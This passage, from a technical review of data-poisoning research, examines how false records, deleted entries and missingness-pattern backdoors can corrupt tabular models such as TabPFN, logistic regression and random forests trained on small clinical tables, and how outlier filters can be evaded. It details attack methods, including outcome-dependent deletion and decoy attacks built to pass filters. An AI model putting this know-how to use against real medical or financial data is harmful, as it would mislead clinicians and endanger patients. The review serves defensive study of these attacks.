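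Genuine duplicates, meaning identical rows with the true label, protected a target from poisoning. Seventeen targets had at least one, and no single false copy reversed a foundation model's prediction for any of them. Five false copies reversed the prediction for only a few, all with three duplicates or fewer. On 26 of the 30 tables no target had a duplicate, but one target in a table of mammography results had 708. A clinical table could contain many duplicates if it records age in bands and symptoms as yes or no, but exact laboratory values make them rare.

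An exact copy of the target is the easiest form of the attack to detect, as Alparslan acknowledges, because a search for duplicates of the new row would find it. That search would miss a false row that only resembles the target, but Alparslan did not test how well such a row works. The attacker must also know the target's values in advance, which is easy for a loan applicant who can alter the lender's records but harder for a clerk who wants to harm a patient whose blood results don't exist yet.

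### How the copy acts inside a foundation model

TabICL and TabPFN make their predictions differently, and Alparslan measured what the false copy changed in each. Both convert every row into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed from the row and its context. Rows that the model treats as similar have embeddings that point in similar directions.

TabICL predicts from the target's embedding alone. Biloš and colleagues had found that most of its predictions can be reproduced by averaging the embeddings of each class and choosing the class whose average is closest in direction to the target's embedding. One false copy among 2,400 rows can hardly move such an average, and both averages kept almost exactly the same direction. The target's own embedding, however, turned towards the average of the wrong class, by roughly 39 degrees with one copy and 59 degrees with five.

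The rotation put the target among different neighbours. About one of its 25 nearest genuine rows carried the wrong label before the attack, and about 21 did after a successful attack with one copy. These neighbours show how far the target's embedding has moved, but they do not cause the wrong prediction, because the last stage of TabICL uses only that embedding. The rule is approximate, since with one copy about a quarter of the reversed targets were still closer to the average of their true class.

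TabPFN takes a weighted vote. It gives each row in the context a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the predicted probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that carry it. Since the copy matches the target in every feature, one might expect it to win the vote alone. For the predictions that a single copy reversed, the average weights were as follows:

| | Before the attack | With one false copy | 
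|---|---|---|
| Genuine rows with the true label | 89% | 23% |
| Genuine rows with the wrong label | 11% | 45% |
| The false copy | – | 31% |

A single copy usually had more weight than any other row, but seldom a majority. The genuine rows of the wrong class, whose combined weight rose about fourfold, supplied the rest of the majority. When there were three copies, they held 72% of the weight in the reversed predictions and usually had a majority without the genuine rows.

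This could explain why the attack works on TabPFN even though it votes much like a nearest-neighbour model. The certificate for nearest neighbours assumes that one false record changes at most one vote. In TabPFN, a false record also changes the weight of every other row, so the certificate does not apply. Alparslan observed these shifts but did not intervene in the models, and so cannot say which internal step produces them.

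Alparslan thinks the foundation models make sound inferences from forged data. Their predictions shifted toward the copy's label, whichever label it was, and shifted more when there were more copies. Genuine duplicates also influenced them. A model unaffected by a nearly perfect match would also be unaffected by a real patient with the same unusual features. The remedy would then be to check the rows and limit who can write them.

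### Corrupting the whole context or only the new row

The same models look much safer when the attacker tries to lower their overall accuracy. Biloš and colleagues, whose experiments Alparslan summarises, corrupted the context without aiming at any one prediction. Reversing the labels of the rows nearest the average of their class lowered accuracy by a few percentage points. Adding a single row with the wrong label at the centre of a class had hardly any effect, whereas a single false row on top of the target has a large one. For targeted attacks on these models, the position of a false row matters more than the number of rows.

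Djilani and colleagues made small changes to the new row and left the context untouched. This kind of attack, called evasion, considerably reduced the accuracy of tabular foundation models. In a hospital, an evasion attacker would need to control the new patient's values, whereas Alparslan's attacker only has to know them and alter someone else's record. Djilani and colleagues also used the context as a defence, gradually replacing its rows with altered examples of the kind an attacker would produce.

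Anwar and colleagues proved that one altered row can force any prediction from a transformer with a single linear layer, a very simple relative of TabICL and TabPFN. Their proof does not cover those two models, which have many layers, but an exact copy had nearly the same effect without any calculation.

### Random label flips reverse the order of the models

In Alparslan's results, logistic regression looks safest and the random forest most exposed, but the order reverses when the attacker flips labels at random. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression lost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy, and a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between classes, lost 5.0. The random forest lost 0.8. On pictures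 of clothing, the same models lost 5.0, 6.0 and 0.2 points, respectively.

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels in four tables of network traffic and malware and compared six types of model. The random forest was the most resilient. With 15% of the labels flipped in one table, its accuracy fell by 8.5%, compared with 15% for a single decision tree.

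The forest's tendency to isolate individual records can explain both results. A randomly flipped label changes each tree's predictions only in the small region around that record, and these regions differ between trees, so the errors tend to cancel out in the vote. The false copy of a target, however, falls in the same region as the target in most of the trees. In logistic regression, each record affects every prediction, so one false record changes any prediction only slightly, but the effects of hundreds add up.

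Averaging over trees does not protect a forest against backdoors, because the false records share a pattern. Khan and Abusaqer used a small white square as the trigger. With 5% of the images poisoned, the forest assigned the attacker's label to every new digit image with the square and to 99% of the clothing images with it. Its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The attack worked nearly as well on both linear models.

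A hospital that tested its decision forest only by flipping labels at random could conclude that the model was robust, even though one well-placed record might reverse almost any single prediction. Ranking models by their resistance to poisoning makes sense only when the attacker's goal is specified.

### Class separation and the range of permitted values

Tables differ in how easily they can be poisoned as much as models do, even when the attacker's goal is the same. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, by Suya, Zhang and colleagues, investigates why. They ran the best available attacks on linear support vector machines trained on several standard data sets, adding 3% of false records each time. The error rate in recognising spam in the Enron collection of emails rose by 32 percentage points. It rose by only 2.4 points on pictures of the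 digits 1 and 7, and by 3.2 points on Adult, a table of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Different attacks usually did about equally well on the same data, which suggests that the data caused the differences in vulnerability.

They explain the differences by three properties. A linear model gives every record a single score, the weighted sum of its features, and all three properties concern these scores:

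- The separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. If it is large, an attacker has to move the boundary a long way before it misclassifies many records.
- The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within each class. A small one leaves few records near the boundary.
- The permitted range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a false record could have. An attacker can use extreme records to pull the boundary, and a wide range allows more extreme ones.

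For the digits 1 and 7, the separation was 6.25 times the standard deviation and 23% of the permitted range. For the Enron emails, it was only 1.18 times the standard deviation and 1% of the range.

A short argument shows why the range matters. The poisoned model minimises its total loss on genuine and false records together, so this total cannot exceed what the clean model would incur on the same records. If L is the clean model's average loss on genuine records, S the permitted range and ε the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones, then

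error after poisoning ≤ L + ε × ℓ(S),

where ℓ(S) is the largest loss that a single false record could cause the clean model. For support vector machines, ℓ(S) is 1 + S. At ε = 3%, a range of 4 adds at most 15 percentage points to the limit. A range of 50 adds more than 100, so the limit says nothing. Range checks on laboratory values reduce S and can help even when every false value that remains looks plausible.

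Suya and colleagues present these as correlations and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also trained linear models on features taken from image networks at different stages of training. Poisoning did less damage when the features separated the classes better, with a correlation of −0.98. This fits the explanation, although better features could also protect a model in other ways.

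The error rate before an attack is a poor guide to how vulnerable the hospital's table is. The model for Adult was wrong about 21.5% of people before any attack, and its accuracy then fell only slightly, while a model for a version of the Enron data had an initial error of 0.2% and lost 33 percentage points of accuracy. The theory is also of limited use for a table of 500 records. For a fixed share of false records, the worst possible damage settles at a level determined by the population once the table is large enough, but a small sample can be more or less vulnerable than its population.

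### Eight small tables and no general rule

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) tests an attack on logistic regression models trained on small tables. The attacker adds records whose labels alternate between the two classes and chooses only their features, to make the model fit the genuine records as badly as possible. The researchers dropped all records with missing values and trained on 30% of the rest, which left training sets about the size of ordinary clinical tables. The table below gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The percentages in its headings are the ratio of false records to genuine ones, and the numbers of training records are approximate.

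| Data set | Training records | Features | Loss at 5% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass fragments | 64 | 9 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Radar signals | 105 | 33 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Breast biopsies | 205 | 9 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Colleges | 233 | 17 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Brand choices | 321 | 10 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Stock market direction | 375 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Banknotes | 412 | 4 | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Spam | 1,380 | 57 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

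With 5% false records, accuracy fell most on the largest table and hardly at all on the smallest. The stock-market model's accuracy had little room to fall, since it was only 51% before the attack. For the biopsies, the closest case to the hospital's, adding ten false records to 205 genuine ones lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and adding 41 lowered it by 9.9. Accuracy can also understate the damage. With 15% or more false records, the predictions for colleges had almost no correlation with the true values, although accuracy had fallen by less than 19 points.

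Moreira Costa and colleagues suggest several reasons for these differences, such as how confidently the clean model classifies each record and how sensitive its weights are to new data. They did not measure these effects and decline to draw a general rule. They also point out that they used the same penalty on large weights for every table, and that this penalty has more effect when a table has fewer records. Relative to the amount of data, it was about 20 times as strong for the glass fragments table as for the spam table. The smallest tables may have resisted the 5% attack partly for this reason, so the results cannot show that small tables are safer.

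The worst case could be more severe than these attacks, because the search that produced them can stop at a good solution without finding the best one. A separate attempt to find the best attack and prove that none was stronger failed in all 128 runs, each with a one-hour limit.

### Groups at the edge of the data

A table that is hard to poison as a whole can still be easy to poison for some of the people in it. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* examines this with linear support vector machines on the Adult table. The researchers defined 4,338 groups of people with low incomes, using up to three characteristics, such as education and type of work. They then added false records to the training data until the model misclassified at least half of the group's members in the test data. The model trained on clean data already misclassified that many in 1,602 of the groups.

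The number of false records needed varied widely among the remaining 2,736 groups. The attack on people who had never married took 1,490, and the attack on divorced people in craft and repair jobs took 281, although the clean model had classified everyone in both groups correctly.

In experiments on artificial data with two features, a group at the edge of its class was easy to attack because the boundary could tilt to take it in without misclassifying many other records. A group in the middle was harder to attack because it had other members of its class on every side, and one such attack needed more than 800 false records. The best predictor of difficulty was this harm to other records, measured as the extra loss that the attacker's desired model would cause on genuine training data. Group size had no clear relationship with difficulty.

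Attacks were also easier when the clean model was inaccurate, whether because of noisy labels or overlapping classes. Jagielski and colleagues found that poisoning harmed a poorly fitting model less, but the two studies measured different things. A model that already makes many errors has less accuracy to lose, and its individual predictions can still be easy to change because the genuine records support them only weakly. Intensive-care outcomes are hard to predict, so the hospital's model may well be of this kind. If so, its patients with unusual combinations of features would be the easiest targets.

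## Experiments in which missing values are the attack

An attacker can also mislead a model just by deleting true entries. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, call this adversarial missingness. It suits data that the attacker cannot alter undetected, such as readings that each sensor digitally signs. They attacked causal structure learning, which infers which variables in a table influence others. The attacker picks a false model in which one of these influences is absent, then selectively hides entries until the remaining values look as if that model had produced them.

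### Complete-case analysis changes the weight of records

The same idea works against a predictive model. Suppose all 500 of the hospital's patients have a lactate value. Of the 100 with high lactate, 30 died (30%), and of the 400 with normal lactate, 20 died (5%). The attacker deletes the lactate values of 26 of the 30 patients who had high lactate and died. Complete-case analysis then drops these 26 patients, leaving 74 with high lactate, of whom four died (5.4%), so lactate appears to make no difference. The attacker has deleted 5.2% of the lactate values and changed none of the other values in the table.

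Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, give the general rule. In a large table, a modeller who uses complete-case analysis in effect chooses the parameters θ that maximise

Σ π(zᵢ) J(zᵢ; θ),

where J measures how well the model fits record zᵢ and π is the probability that the attacker leaves the record complete. In the example, π is 4/30 for patients who had high lactate and died, and 1 for everyone else. The 30 deaths therefore count as four.

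The attacker has to consider both the lactate value and the outcome when choosing which values to delete. If he deleted half of the high lactate values regardless of outcome, the death rate among the remaining high-lactate patients would still be about 30%. If he deleted the lactate values of half the patients who died, whatever those values were, the death rate would fall to 18% in the high-lactate group and 2.6% in the low-lactate group. The odds ratio for death between the two groups would stay at 8.1, so logistic regression would give lactate the same weight and only underestimate everyone's risk.

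A crude version of the attack is easy to spot if the table was originally complete, because every patient without a lactate value died. It is harder to spot when some values were already missing. If a third of the patients lack a value before the attack and die as often as the rest, the same attack on the other two thirds raises the death rate among patients without a value from 10% to about 18%. A reader might attribute the higher rate to staff having no time for blood tests in the worst emergencies.

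### Mean imputation puts a false value in the gap

Mean imputation keeps the 26 patients and gives each the average of the remaining lactate values. In a linear regression on lactate alone, patients at the average do not affect the slope, so it is the same as in complete-case analysis.

With more features, the filled-in values can do harm themselves. Suppose a patient with very low blood pressure and a lactate of 9 died, and the average lactate is 2. If an attacker deletes the 9, the hospital's own imputation software replaces it with 2, a false but unremarkable value. The model then links the death to blood pressure. Enough such records tilt the boundary between predicted deaths and predicted survivals until it depends on blood pressure alone.

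Koyuncu and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial data set of two features. A logistic regression trained on the complete data used both. When they hid the first feature in 8.4% of the records and filled the gaps with its mean, the boundary rotated until only the second feature mattered. The coefficient of the first feature had a p-value of 0.688, so a modeller would see no evidence that the feature was relevant. Accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%, because the second feature separated the classes almost as well on its own. Someone checking only overall accuracy would again hardly notice the attack, and a doctor who read the model to learn which measurements matter would be misled.

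### Tests on four tables

Koyuncu and colleagues decide which entries to hide by training a small neural network that gives each record a probability of losing the chosen feature. The training pushes the modeller's final coefficients towards those of a model fitted without that feature, and penalises each additional hidden entry. In this target model, the other features take over as much of the prediction as they can. The attacker sees the whole training table and knows the type of model and how the modeller will handle missing values.

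They tested the attack on house prices, wine quality, credit risk and diabetes progression, each time trying to discredit one feature that was highly significant in the complete data. The paper gives the sizes of the wine and credit tables. The housing table has 20,640 rows according to Inria's *The California housing dataset*, and the diabetes table has 442 according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_diabetes*. The attacker had 90% of the credit records and 80% of the others. The last three columns of the table below give the share of the feature's entries that each attack hid, with the approximate number of records in brackets.

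| Data set | Training records | Feature | Attack on mean imputation | Attack on complete-case analysis | Attack on regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 16,500 | Median income | 18.1% (3,000) | 40.2% (6,600) | 41.1% (6,800) |
| Wine | 5,200 | Alcohol | 5.5% (290) | 14.9% (770) | 15.3% (800) |
| Credit | 900 | Instalment rate | 4.5% (40) | 9.2% (80) | 9.0% (80) |
| Diabetes | 354 | Sex | not tried | 12.5% (44) | not tried |

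Regression imputation predicts each missing value from the complete columns. Two attacks on the housing table hid about 40% of the income values. In the other attacks, the share hidden ranged from 4.5% to 18.1%. Attacks on mean imputation needed the fewest deletions on every table where it was tested, probably because each deletion also creates a false value.

Every attack succeeded against the remedy it was designed to defeat, meaning that the feature's p-value, averaged over 20 random draws of the missing entries, rose above 0.05. In the diabetes data, hiding the sex of about 44 people changed the coefficient for sex from −23.1 to 0.5. When the researchers hid the same number of entries at random as a control, the feature remained significant in every case, so the choice of entries, rather than the amount of missing data, caused the result.

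The attacks affected accuracy to different degrees. On the wine data, accuracy on untouched records stayed at about 72%. On the credit data it fell from 80% to 78%, a difference of two people in a test set of 100. The attack on the housing data was much easier to notice, because the normalised squared error rose from 0.42 to about 0.59. Other coefficients also shifted to compensate for the missing influence of income. With the complete data, the model predicted a slightly lower price as the average number of rooms increased, but after the attack it predicted a higher one. A reader who knew the subject could notice such suspicious changes only by comparing the model with an earlier one.

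Koyuncu and colleagues did not vary the size of any table, and their four tables differ in much more than size. In the complete data, the coefficients for instalment rate and sex, the features attacked in the two smallest tables, were about 3.5 standard errors from zero, while the one for alcohol was about 14. An attack succeeds once the coefficient is within about two standard errors of zero, so instalment rate and sex were much easier to discredit. Features in small tables would often be easier to discredit, because standard errors grow as the number of records falls, so the coefficient starts closer to the threshold. Hiding a given share of entries should still shift the coefficient by about the same amount in a table of any size, because the formula for complete-case analysis contains only probabilities.

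### When the attacker expects a different remedy

In the same experiments, the researchers also applied each attack to remedies it was not designed for, which helps show whether a hospital could protect itself by not revealing how it handles missing data. One of these remedies was MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), which predicts each incomplete column from the others and adds random variation. The table lists the data sets on which each attack made the feature insignificant. The diabetes data were used only for the attack designed for complete-case analysis, against that remedy and MICE.

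| Remedy the modeller used | Attack designed for mean imputation | Attack designed for complete-case analysis | Attack designed for regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | housing, wine, credit | housing, wine, credit | housing, wine, credit |
| Complete-case analysis | credit | housing, wine, credit, diabetes | housing, wine, credit |
| Regression imputation | credit | wine, credit | housing, wine, credit |
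| MICE | credit | credit, diabetes | credit |

The attack designed for mean imputation seldom worked against other methods, except on the credit data, where the feature was less significant to begin with than those in the housing and wine data. This attack probably depends on the false values that mean imputation inserts. The other two attacks transferred much better, so keeping the choice of remedy secret offers little protection. Regression imputation learns to fill gaps from the records that still contain the feature, so it relies on the same distorted selection of records as complete-case analysis.

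MICE was the most robust remedy, but it failed on the two smallest datasets. It also did worse on the wine data than it appears to in the table. Under the two stronger attacks, the p-value for alcohol rose from 4 × 10⁻⁴³ to between 0.001 and 0.003, which puts the coefficient roughly three standard errors from zero instead of 14. In a dataset a tenth of the size, the same coefficient would be about one standard error from zero, and the attack would have counted as a success.

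Koyuncu and colleagues filled each gap only once, so these results do not quite test multiple imputation as statisticians recommend it. They note that pooling several estimates could weaken the attack. However, pooling also widens the standard errors, which could make a feature more likely to lose its significance.

### Searching for the worst pattern of gaps

No one seems to have published an independent replication of these attacks, but *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions with a different method. Its program, SAVAGE, tries simple rules for which rows lose an entry and keeps the one that most harms the final model. It requires no information about how the imputation or the model works, because it reruns both for every rule it tries. The researchers intend it for testing how much plausible data errors could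 harm a model, whether or not they are deliberate.

One of their tables describes 905 people in India, some with type 2 diabetes. When up to 10% of rows could have gaps, the most damaging rule deleted entries for people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.95 to 0.81. When up to 30% of rows could have gaps, it fell to 0.36. The model still scored 0.88 and 0.87 under rules written by hand for the same data in an earlier benchmark. Those rules differed mainly in that they ignored the outcome. As in the lactate example, gaps are most harmful when they depend on the outcome as well as on the features.

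Zhu and colleagues compared more ways of handling gaps. The figures below are AUCs for logistic regression on Adult, the US census table, when half the rows could have gaps. A model that ranks people at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Remedy | AUC under the worst rule found |
|---|---|
| Median imputation | 0.36 |
| Mean imputation | 0.39 |
| Iterative imputation (repeated regressions) | 0.53 |
| Imputation from the most similar records | 0.67 |

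Median imputation did worse than mean imputation in all the experiments, although statisticians often prefer the median because extreme values hardly affect it. Many of the features had only two values. Deleting enough 1s from such a feature switches its median from 1 to 0, and every gap is then filled with the wrong value, while the mean changes gradually. Automated tools that choose the data preparation offered no reliable protection. On the Adult dataset, the AUC with four of them was between 0.32 and 0.46.

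The choice of remedy mattered more for some models than for others. With gaps in 30% of the Adult rows, the best and worst remedies differed by 0.3 in AUC for a neural network, 0.2 for a decision tree and 0.1 for a random forest. A hospital that uses a random forest therefore depends less on choosing the right remedy. Neither these experiments nor those of Koyuncu and colleagues included boosted trees that accept gaps without imputation. The possible-worlds certificates for naive Bayes would cover such gaps, however the attacker chose them.

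SAVAGE did more damage by erasing entries than two established poisoning attacks did by altering them. With 10% of the Adult rows affected, the AUC of logistic regression was 0.58 under SAVAGE and 0.79 and 0.83 under the other attacks. The comparison does not show that gaps are more harmful than false values, because SAVAGE optimises the choice of rows, whereas the other attacks select rows at random and optimise only the new values. When SAVAGE optimised both gaps and false labels, the false labels were more harmful. On a table of employees, false labels in 25% of the rows did about as much harm as gaps in 50%.

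An experiment on 3.2 million US mortgage applications comes closest to testing whether the size of the table matters. To save time, the researchers searched for harmful rules for erasing entries in a sample of 1% of the rows, then applied the same rules to the whole table. The models performed about equally badly on both, which suggests that the share of erased entries matters rather than their number. But even the sample had about 32,000 rows, so the result may not hold for a table of 500, where chance plays a much larger part.

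In a further experiment on the table of 442 diabetes patients, the model predicted a range for each patient that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The standard method's ranges contained the true value for 96.2% of patients when the model was trained on complete data, and for 91.7% after SAVAGE had hidden about a fifth of one column. With a version of the method designed for missing values, coverage fell from 95% to 89%. That version's guarantee assumes that the gaps do not depend on the outcome once the features are known, and SAVAGE is designed to violate this assumption.

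Genuine gaps may often break it as well. Zhu and colleagues tried to predict where the gaps were in more than 1,100 incomplete columns of public census tables, using the other columns. Their F1 score was above 0.9 for 91% of the incomplete columns. A systematic pattern of gaps is therefore normal and not in itself a sign of an attack.

### Whether a gap does less harm than a false value

In the worst case, erasing values is about as strong an attack on linear regression as falsifying them, even though the gaps are visible. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*. Their attacker sees the whole table and may blank up to a share η of each column. Even the best method then has an error that does not vanish, however many records there are. In almost all settings, this error is within a constant factor of what it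 would be if the attacker could replace the entries with any values.

The proof, like the argument for the lethal dose conjecture, uses two possible worlds in which different rules connect the features to the outcome. The researchers pair patients from one world with patients from the other so that each pair differs in as few entries as possible. The attacker then blanks the entries that differ, which makes the two tables identical without his having to hide any outcomes.

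When the table has d features, the threshold at which no method can learn anything useful is on the order of η = 1/√d, or 10% of each column for 100 features. The theorem guarantees complete failure only from η = 7/√d, which is 70% for 100 features and more than 100% for the hospital's 20. For a table as narrow as the hospital's, the theorem proves that some error is unavoidable but not that erasure can defeat every method.

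The theorem also assumes that the features are unrelated, so that a missing value cannot be estimated from the others. Clinical measurements are often related. For example, mean blood pressure can be estimated fairly well from the systolic and diastolic values, so an attacker who hid only the mean would achieve little. An earlier theoretical paper, *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020), recommends repairing damaged records first when the data contain such redundancy.

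Some newer work studies missing values and false data together. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) describes experiments with 12 data holders, each with 512 records, and combines several amounts of missing data with zero, one or two attackers. The missing values in these experiments make the defender's task harder but are not part of the attack.

### A pattern of gaps as a backdoor trigger

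Many clinical models also receive a missingness mask. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) notes that gaps in the data can be informative. In the lactate example, a mask would not restore the lost connection between lactate and death, and it would give the attacker another input to exploit.

In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor whose trigger is a particular pattern of measured and missing cells. *CatBack* (2025) points out that a value outside a feature's normal range is easily recognised as an outlier. A pattern of gaps avoids this problem because a missing cell has no value to check.

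The data came from a public collection of intensive-care records. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) had prepared these records as a standard test in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*. The model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital from 17 measurements, such as heart rate and temperature, over the first 48 hours. This gives 816 cells per patient, about 57% of them empty. Joe and colleagues gave the chosen pattern to a small share of the training records and reversed their outcomes. They used another neural network to generate patterns that resemble genuine ones.

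The attack succeeded in 98% of attempts against a linear model when 0.4% of the training records were poisoned. An earlier trigger, from *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021), slightly altered the measured values and needed 3% of the records to reach the same success rate. That trigger left empty cells empty, so it could use less than half of the table. It worked better in a hypothetical version in which the attacker could also alter imputed cells, so the missing values hindered this attack, although they made the attack on the mask possible.

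Joe and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the model's death warnings are right and what share of deaths it predicts. With 2% of the records poisoned, this area fell by up to 0.45 for records with the trigger. All four models they tested, one linear and three neural networks, then did worse on these records than random guessing, which scores 0.115. For records without the trigger, the area fell by about 0.01 on average. For most of the models, the attacker could also mainly harm predictions for patients who weighed more than 80 kilograms.

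This table is incomplete but not small, with 21,139 records including the test data, so a poisoning rate of 0.4% is at most 85 records and 2% is at most 423. Deaths made up 13.5% of the training records, so an attacker who relabelled deaths as survivals at a poisoning rate of 2% falsified about 15% of the deaths. At 5%, the attacker falsified 37% of them, and the models became noticeably worse at recognising ordinary deaths, which could have revealed the attack.

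Koyuncu's attacker only deletes true entries, but this one also falsifies outcomes and invents measurements where the pattern requires ones that nobody took. He must also impose the pattern on the new patient's record at prediction time. Joe and colleagues consider manual inspection very unlikely to reveal the attack, but they base this on a numerical measure of similarity between patterns and did not ask anyone to inspect the records. All the poisoned records in an experiment appear to share one pattern. Two genuine patients are unlikely to have the same pattern across all 816 cells, so a simple search for repeated patterns would probably find the poisoned records.

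For the hospital's table, 0.4% would be two records, while 85 records would be 17% of the table. No experiment shows which figure is closer. The earlier argument about logistic regression implies that the number of poisoned records should matter more than their share if no genuine patient has the pattern. Such patterns are easy to find with 816 mask inputs. But a table with one value per measurement and ten incomplete features has only 1,024 possible patterns. Any pattern that looked ordinary would probably also belong to several genuine patients, whose true outcomes would contradict the false ones.

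Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is difficult if the model does not receive the mask. A hospital could leave the mask out, but the model would then lose whatever it could learn about patients' health from the genuine gaps. Leaving it out would also not stop the attacks of Koyuncu and colleagues, which work without a mask.

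## Tests of detection and filtering when records are few

A hospital that suspects tampering could try to find the false records and delete them before training. Detection methods look for unusual features, such as extreme values, outcomes that don't fit, or a pattern that several records share. This is harder with a table of 500 records, which has few false records to form a pattern and few genuine ones to show what is normal.

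### Five false records among 500

Suppose five of the 500 records in the hospital's table are false, and a detector flags 80% of false records and 5% of genuine ones. It would flag four false records and about 25 genuine ones, so only 14% of the flagged records would be false. For half of them to be false, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of genuine records.

A clerk who spent five minutes on each alarm could check all 29 in under two and a half hours. In a table of 50,000 records with five false ones, the same detector would raise about 2,500 alarms, which would take more than 200 hours to check. A small table is therefore an advantage if the hospital can check flagged records against an independent source.

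Deleting flagged records without checking them is dangerous because detectors tend to flag unusual patients, and in this table those who died are unusual. Suppose the attacker relabelled five of the 50 deaths as survivals, and ten of the 25 false alarms are genuine deaths. Deleting every flagged record would remove four false survivals, but also ten of the 45 deaths still recorded correctly, twice as many as the attacker relabelled.

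The number of alarms is also weak evidence of whether an attack took place. Without any false records, the detector would still raise about 25 alarms, give or take five, so 29 would look normal. In a table of 50,000 records with the same share of false ones, it would raise about 2,875 alarms instead of 2,500, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 100. An analyst could then tell from the count that something was wrong, even without knowing which alarms were correct.

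The hospital also can't easily measure how well its detector works. If it planted five false records as a test and the detector found four, the true detection rate could be between about 30% and nearly 100%.

### Outlier filters and attacks designed to pass them

The oldest approach is to remove records that look abnormal. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. Each filter scores every record by how abnormal it is and removes the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and the model is trained on the rest. Such a filter would remove about 25 records from the hospital's table, including two or three of patients who died, whether or not anyone had tampered with the data.

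The filters differ in what they treat as abnormal, and each has a weakness that an attacker can use:

| Filter | Records it removes | How false records can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Class average | Those far from the average of their class | Stay just inside the permitted distance |
| Slab | Those far from their class average along the line that joins the two class averages | Stay just inside the permitted distance on that line |
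| Loss | Those that a model trained on the whole table fits badly | Pull the model far enough that it fits them well |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Those that do not follow the main patterns of correlation between features | Form a group large enough to count as a main pattern |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Lie close to one another |

The filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but none of those attacks had been designed to evade filters. The researchers then designed some that were. In two of these, the attacker first chooses a "decoy", an inaccurate model that the attacker wants the hospital to end up with. To find one, the attacker takes test records that the clean model fits badly, reverses their labels, adds copies of them to the training data and trains a model on the result. The decoy makes many errors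 on new records but still fits the genuine training data fairly well, so the attacker doesn't need many false records to make it the best fit.

The attacker then looks for false records that would lead training to the decoy. Training stops where the pulls of all records on the parameters cancel out. If ∇ℓ is the pull of one record, the false records must therefore satisfy

Σ ∇ℓ(genuine records) + Σ ∇ℓ(false records) = 0

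at the decoy's parameters, apart from a term for any penalty on large weights. The attacker also requires that the false records stay within the limits of the filters and that the decoy fit them well, which gets them past the loss filter.

Adding 3% false records raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, despite the filters. One of the decoy attacks took 27 seconds to find false emails that raised the error to 17%, while an older search method took 286 minutes. The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the test data and the type of model. The strongest attack still raised the error on the emails to 19% when the attacker did not know the test data.

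The older method had to group the false records close together. When it didn't, the loss and SVD filters kept the error on the emails to 11% or less. Koh and colleagues also proved that grouping does little to limit the attack. Against logistic regression or a support vector machine, an attacker can achieve the same result with copies of just two records, one in each class, as with any set of false records. A search for repeated records would find exact copies, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

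The proof allows fractions of a copy, which matters when there are few copies. An attacker with 124 false emails can divide them between the two classes in almost any proportion, but one with five false patients can divide them in only six ways. Having so few also makes it harder to evade the nearest-neighbour filter by grouping false records together. In a group of five, each record has only four false neighbours, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is a genuine patient, who may be far enough away for the filter to catch the record. With a sixth record, each would have five false neighbours close by, and the filter would miss them all.

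The same filter tends to remove the records of genuine patients with rare conditions. If three of the hospital's 500 patients have an unusual disease, each has only two similar neighbours and looks isolated. In a table of 50,000, about 300 patients would have the disease, and the filter would keep most of their records.

A filter that relies on class averages should be more stable, because a few records can't move an average far. Koh and colleagues make this argument for 3% false records, but when an outcome is rare, the share of false records within its class can be much higher. In the hospital's table, 3% is 15 records. If the attacker records them all as deaths, he adds 15 false deaths to 50 genuine ones, a ratio of 30%. When the researchers added 30% false records to a set of images of the digits 1 and 7, an attack designed without regard to its effect on the filter raised the error by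 1.1 percentage points, and one designed to account for that effect raised it by 7.5.

The smallest training set in these tests had 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, and the attacks did less damage there than on the emails. This is probably because the two classes were easy to separate, as were the digits 1 and 7, where the attacks also did less damage despite a larger set of 13,007 images. The emails had more features (5,116) than training records (4,137), which gave the attacker many ways to make a false record influential without making it look strange. An attacker would have fewer ways to do this in a table with 20 features, so the filters might do better on it.

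Missing values make these filters less effective. The hospital has to fill the gaps before it can measure the distance between two patients. Mean imputation moves a record with many gaps towards the average of the data, so the record looks more ordinary than it is. An attacker could blank the entries that would reveal a false record, although those entries may also be what makes it effective.

### Checking labels against similar patients

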